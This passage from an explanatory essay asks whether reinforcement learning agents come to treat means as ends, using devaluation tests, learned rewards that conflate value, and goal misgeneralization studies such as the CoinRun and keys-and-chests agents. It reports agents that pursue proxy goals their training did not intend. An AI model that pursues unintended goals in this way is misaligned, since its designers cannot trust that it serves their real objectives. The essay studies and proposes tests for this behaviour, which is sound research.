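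If the agent then walks through the corridor to the devalued box a few times with learning switched on, an outdated estimate of future reward should fall. Rigoli notes that rats gradually stop working for a cue that food no longer follows, as one would expect of a correctable estimate, but still counts such stored value as part of what the animal wants. The disagreement is partly about what to call an end, but the two possibilities have different consequences for a network. Further experience can correct an outdated estimate, while an agent that wants to be in room 1 could know exactly what the box gives and still go to the room.

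### Cues that signal other cues

Devaluation can have even less effect on cues further from the food. In second-order conditioning, an animal first learns that a light signals food, then learns that a tone signals the light, with no food given in this second stage. *Do rats learn conditional independence?* describes an experiment by Holland and Rescorla in which devaluing the food reduced rats' responses to the first cue but not to the second. Rigoli takes such results to mean that the second cue is an end, independent of the food.

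Another explanation is that the second cue triggers the response directly, as in a habit. *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* discusses evidence for this, and also evidence that the second cue works through the first. The response alone can't show whether a rat likes the tone or merely reacts to it. Rats do work for second-order cues. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, they pressed a lever more for a cue that had signalled a food cue than for a comparison cue. But that test involved no devaluation, and Rigoli points out that nobody has tested whether animals work for a second-order cue after the food has lost its value.

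The order of learning may also matter. In *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, rats linked two cues before either signalled food, and devaluation did reduce their response to the more distant cue. An experimenter could let some agents explore the doors and rooms before adding any rewards. If those agents responded to devaluation more than agents that learned the route and the reward together, the order of learning would partly explain why the second group persisted.

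### Rewards that make the means valuable

The original training may have rewarded the agent for being in room 1. Designers sometimes do this on purpose, because rewarding intermediate steps speeds up learning. Marklund and colleagues show that it can also happen by accident when a reward function is learned from human choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may prefer the taste or may only want to be healthy, and we can't tell which from the choice alone.

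In Marklund and colleagues' model, a person comparing two short sequences of events adds up the rewards in each and the value they expect to follow. The standard learning method assumes that the person counts only the rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons of single steps that link all the states, this method learns a reward equal to the value of each state plus a constant.

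A person might prefer to see the agent enter room 1 only because the better box is there. The learned reward could then be 4 for entering room 1 and 2 for entering room 2, although neither room is worth anything without its box. After O1 falls to 1, door A is worth 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9 and door B is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. The agent takes door A 86% of the time, as in the earlier example, because the reward for entering room 1 is again 2 higher than the reward for entering room 2. Retraining episodes start inside room 1, so they never correct the reward for entering it.

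A weaker mixture of reward and value can also cause trouble. Marklund and colleagues define a learned reward r̂ as conflating the two if

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\kappa)\,r + \kappa V_*,$$

where r is the true reward and V∗ is the value of a state under the best policy. The numbers c and k only rescale and shift the reward, with c positive, and κ is the degree of conflation, from just above 0 to 1. In their three-state example, where an agent must pass through a costly state to reach a goal, any fixed κ leads to the worst possible result if the goal's reward is large enough and returning to it takes long enough.

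When people's choices produce a learned reward equal to value, the goal's reward M only has to exceed (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), where ε is the chance of leaving the neutral state at each attempt. For ε = 1/15, that is about 1.08. The two-room case is less dangerous because each episode ends at the box, so the agent can't stay in room 1 forever. Marklund and colleagues also expect real learned rewards to be messier than their definition allows. The experimenter can check for the problem by looking at the reward the training system gives for entering room 1 when the room is empty.

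An agent may also pursue a means more than it should when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect keys and open chests, but rewarded it only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen.

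This looks like a means that has become an end, but it could also be a habit of moving towards anything that looks like a key. It also wasn't a devaluation test, because the chests hadn't lost value. In the same study, agents were trained on CoinRun, a game in which the agent has to reach a coin. Agents that always found the coin at the far right learned to go right and mostly ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this problem. In the two-room case, some of the original training episodes could likewise have O1 somewhere else and nothing in room 1, so that the agent learns to distinguish the outcome from the room.

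### When the actor and critic disagree

The CoinRun agents had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward to guide the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave much higher values near the end of a level, whether or not the coin was there. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases. The actor had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall that the critic had learned to value.

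A devaluation could produce a similar mismatch between the actor and the critic. Retraining inside room 1 might lower the critic's estimate for the start room through shared weights but leave the actor's choice of A unchanged. An experimenter who looked only at the critic would think the lower value had carried over to the choice of door. But in this type of agent, the critic doesn't influence the actor once the weights are frozen, so persistence would not show that the agent valued room 1. Planning doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since MuZero plans and still failed the LoCA test.

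To check, the experimenter can let the actor practise on stored or imagined episodes, using the critic's current estimates. If the actor then switches to B, the new value was available but hadn't yet affected its choice. Because this practice trains the upstream action, the switch can help explain why the actor failed the devaluation test, but it doesn't count as passing.

Different measures can also give different results in people. In *Model‐Free and Model‐Based Learning in Human Fear Conditioning*, participants learned that one cue signalled a shock and another didn't, and the researchers then removed the shock electrode. On the next trial, sweating no longer differed reliably between the two cues (p = .208), but the startle reflex did (p = .002). The evidence that removing the electrode affected the two measures differently is modest, because the drop in the sweating difference was not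 significant (p = .070).

### Old goals after new training

Agents can also keep pursuing an old goal after training on a new one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents learned only one goal, and the other 96 learned a second goal after the first. The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes the agents had never seen.

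The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object from three quarters of an agent's choices and used the scores to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds.

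A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises the goal's value to 1.4. Training on a blue diamond gives blue and diamond 0.7 each. Training on a red cross then gives red and cross 0.7 each and leaves blue and diamond unchanged. If the first goal is a red diamond instead, red is already worth 0.7 when training on the red cross begins. That training adds 0.35 each to red and cross, so the red diamond ends up at 1.75 and the red cross at only 1.4. In the real agents too, a shared feature grew stronger and the new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have.

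Brown and Young's model also used other features of the training, including how easily agents learn each colour and shape. When they limited the model to the last goal, its prediction error rose from 0.151 to 0.204, while random guessing gave 0.368. Ignoring the order of the goals raised the error only to 0.153. They trained each agent only once, but the persistence appeared across many combinations of goals.

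The persistence in these two-stage runs is related to devaluation, but the runs weren't a devaluation test. The agents never found that the old goal had stopped giving reward. They also went straight to the objects, so the runs didn't test an upstream action. A closer design would put the blue diamond in the second-stage mazes as an unrewarded object, which lowers its value in Brown and Young's model, and then test whether the agent still enters a passage that it had learned leads to blue diamonds.

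Consistent preferences don't show that an agent evaluates outcomes either. Simple reflexes of different strengths, such as moving towards crosses more readily than towards rings, could produce the same scores. The same ambiguity arose in a preliminary experiment with an agent of about 5 million weights that played Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward for killing cows, and transplanted some of the fine-tuned weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original perform about as well on the new task as the fine-tuned copy.

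Those weights might evaluate actions against a goal, or they might only strengthen immediate reactions to things like cows. The researcher judged the evidence inconclusive. Attempts to find explicit goals in the agent's internal activity had also failed, because that activity gave no more information about the agent's likely goals than the game state did.

Transplants could be more informative in the two-room case. The experimenter could take the weight changes that devalued O1 in an agent for which A led to O1, and add them to an agent for which B led to O1. The second agent should choose B less often if the changes lower the value of O1, and A less often if they weaken the tendency to choose A. This would work only if the two agents store what they have learned in similar weights, which is more likely if both started as copies of the same network.
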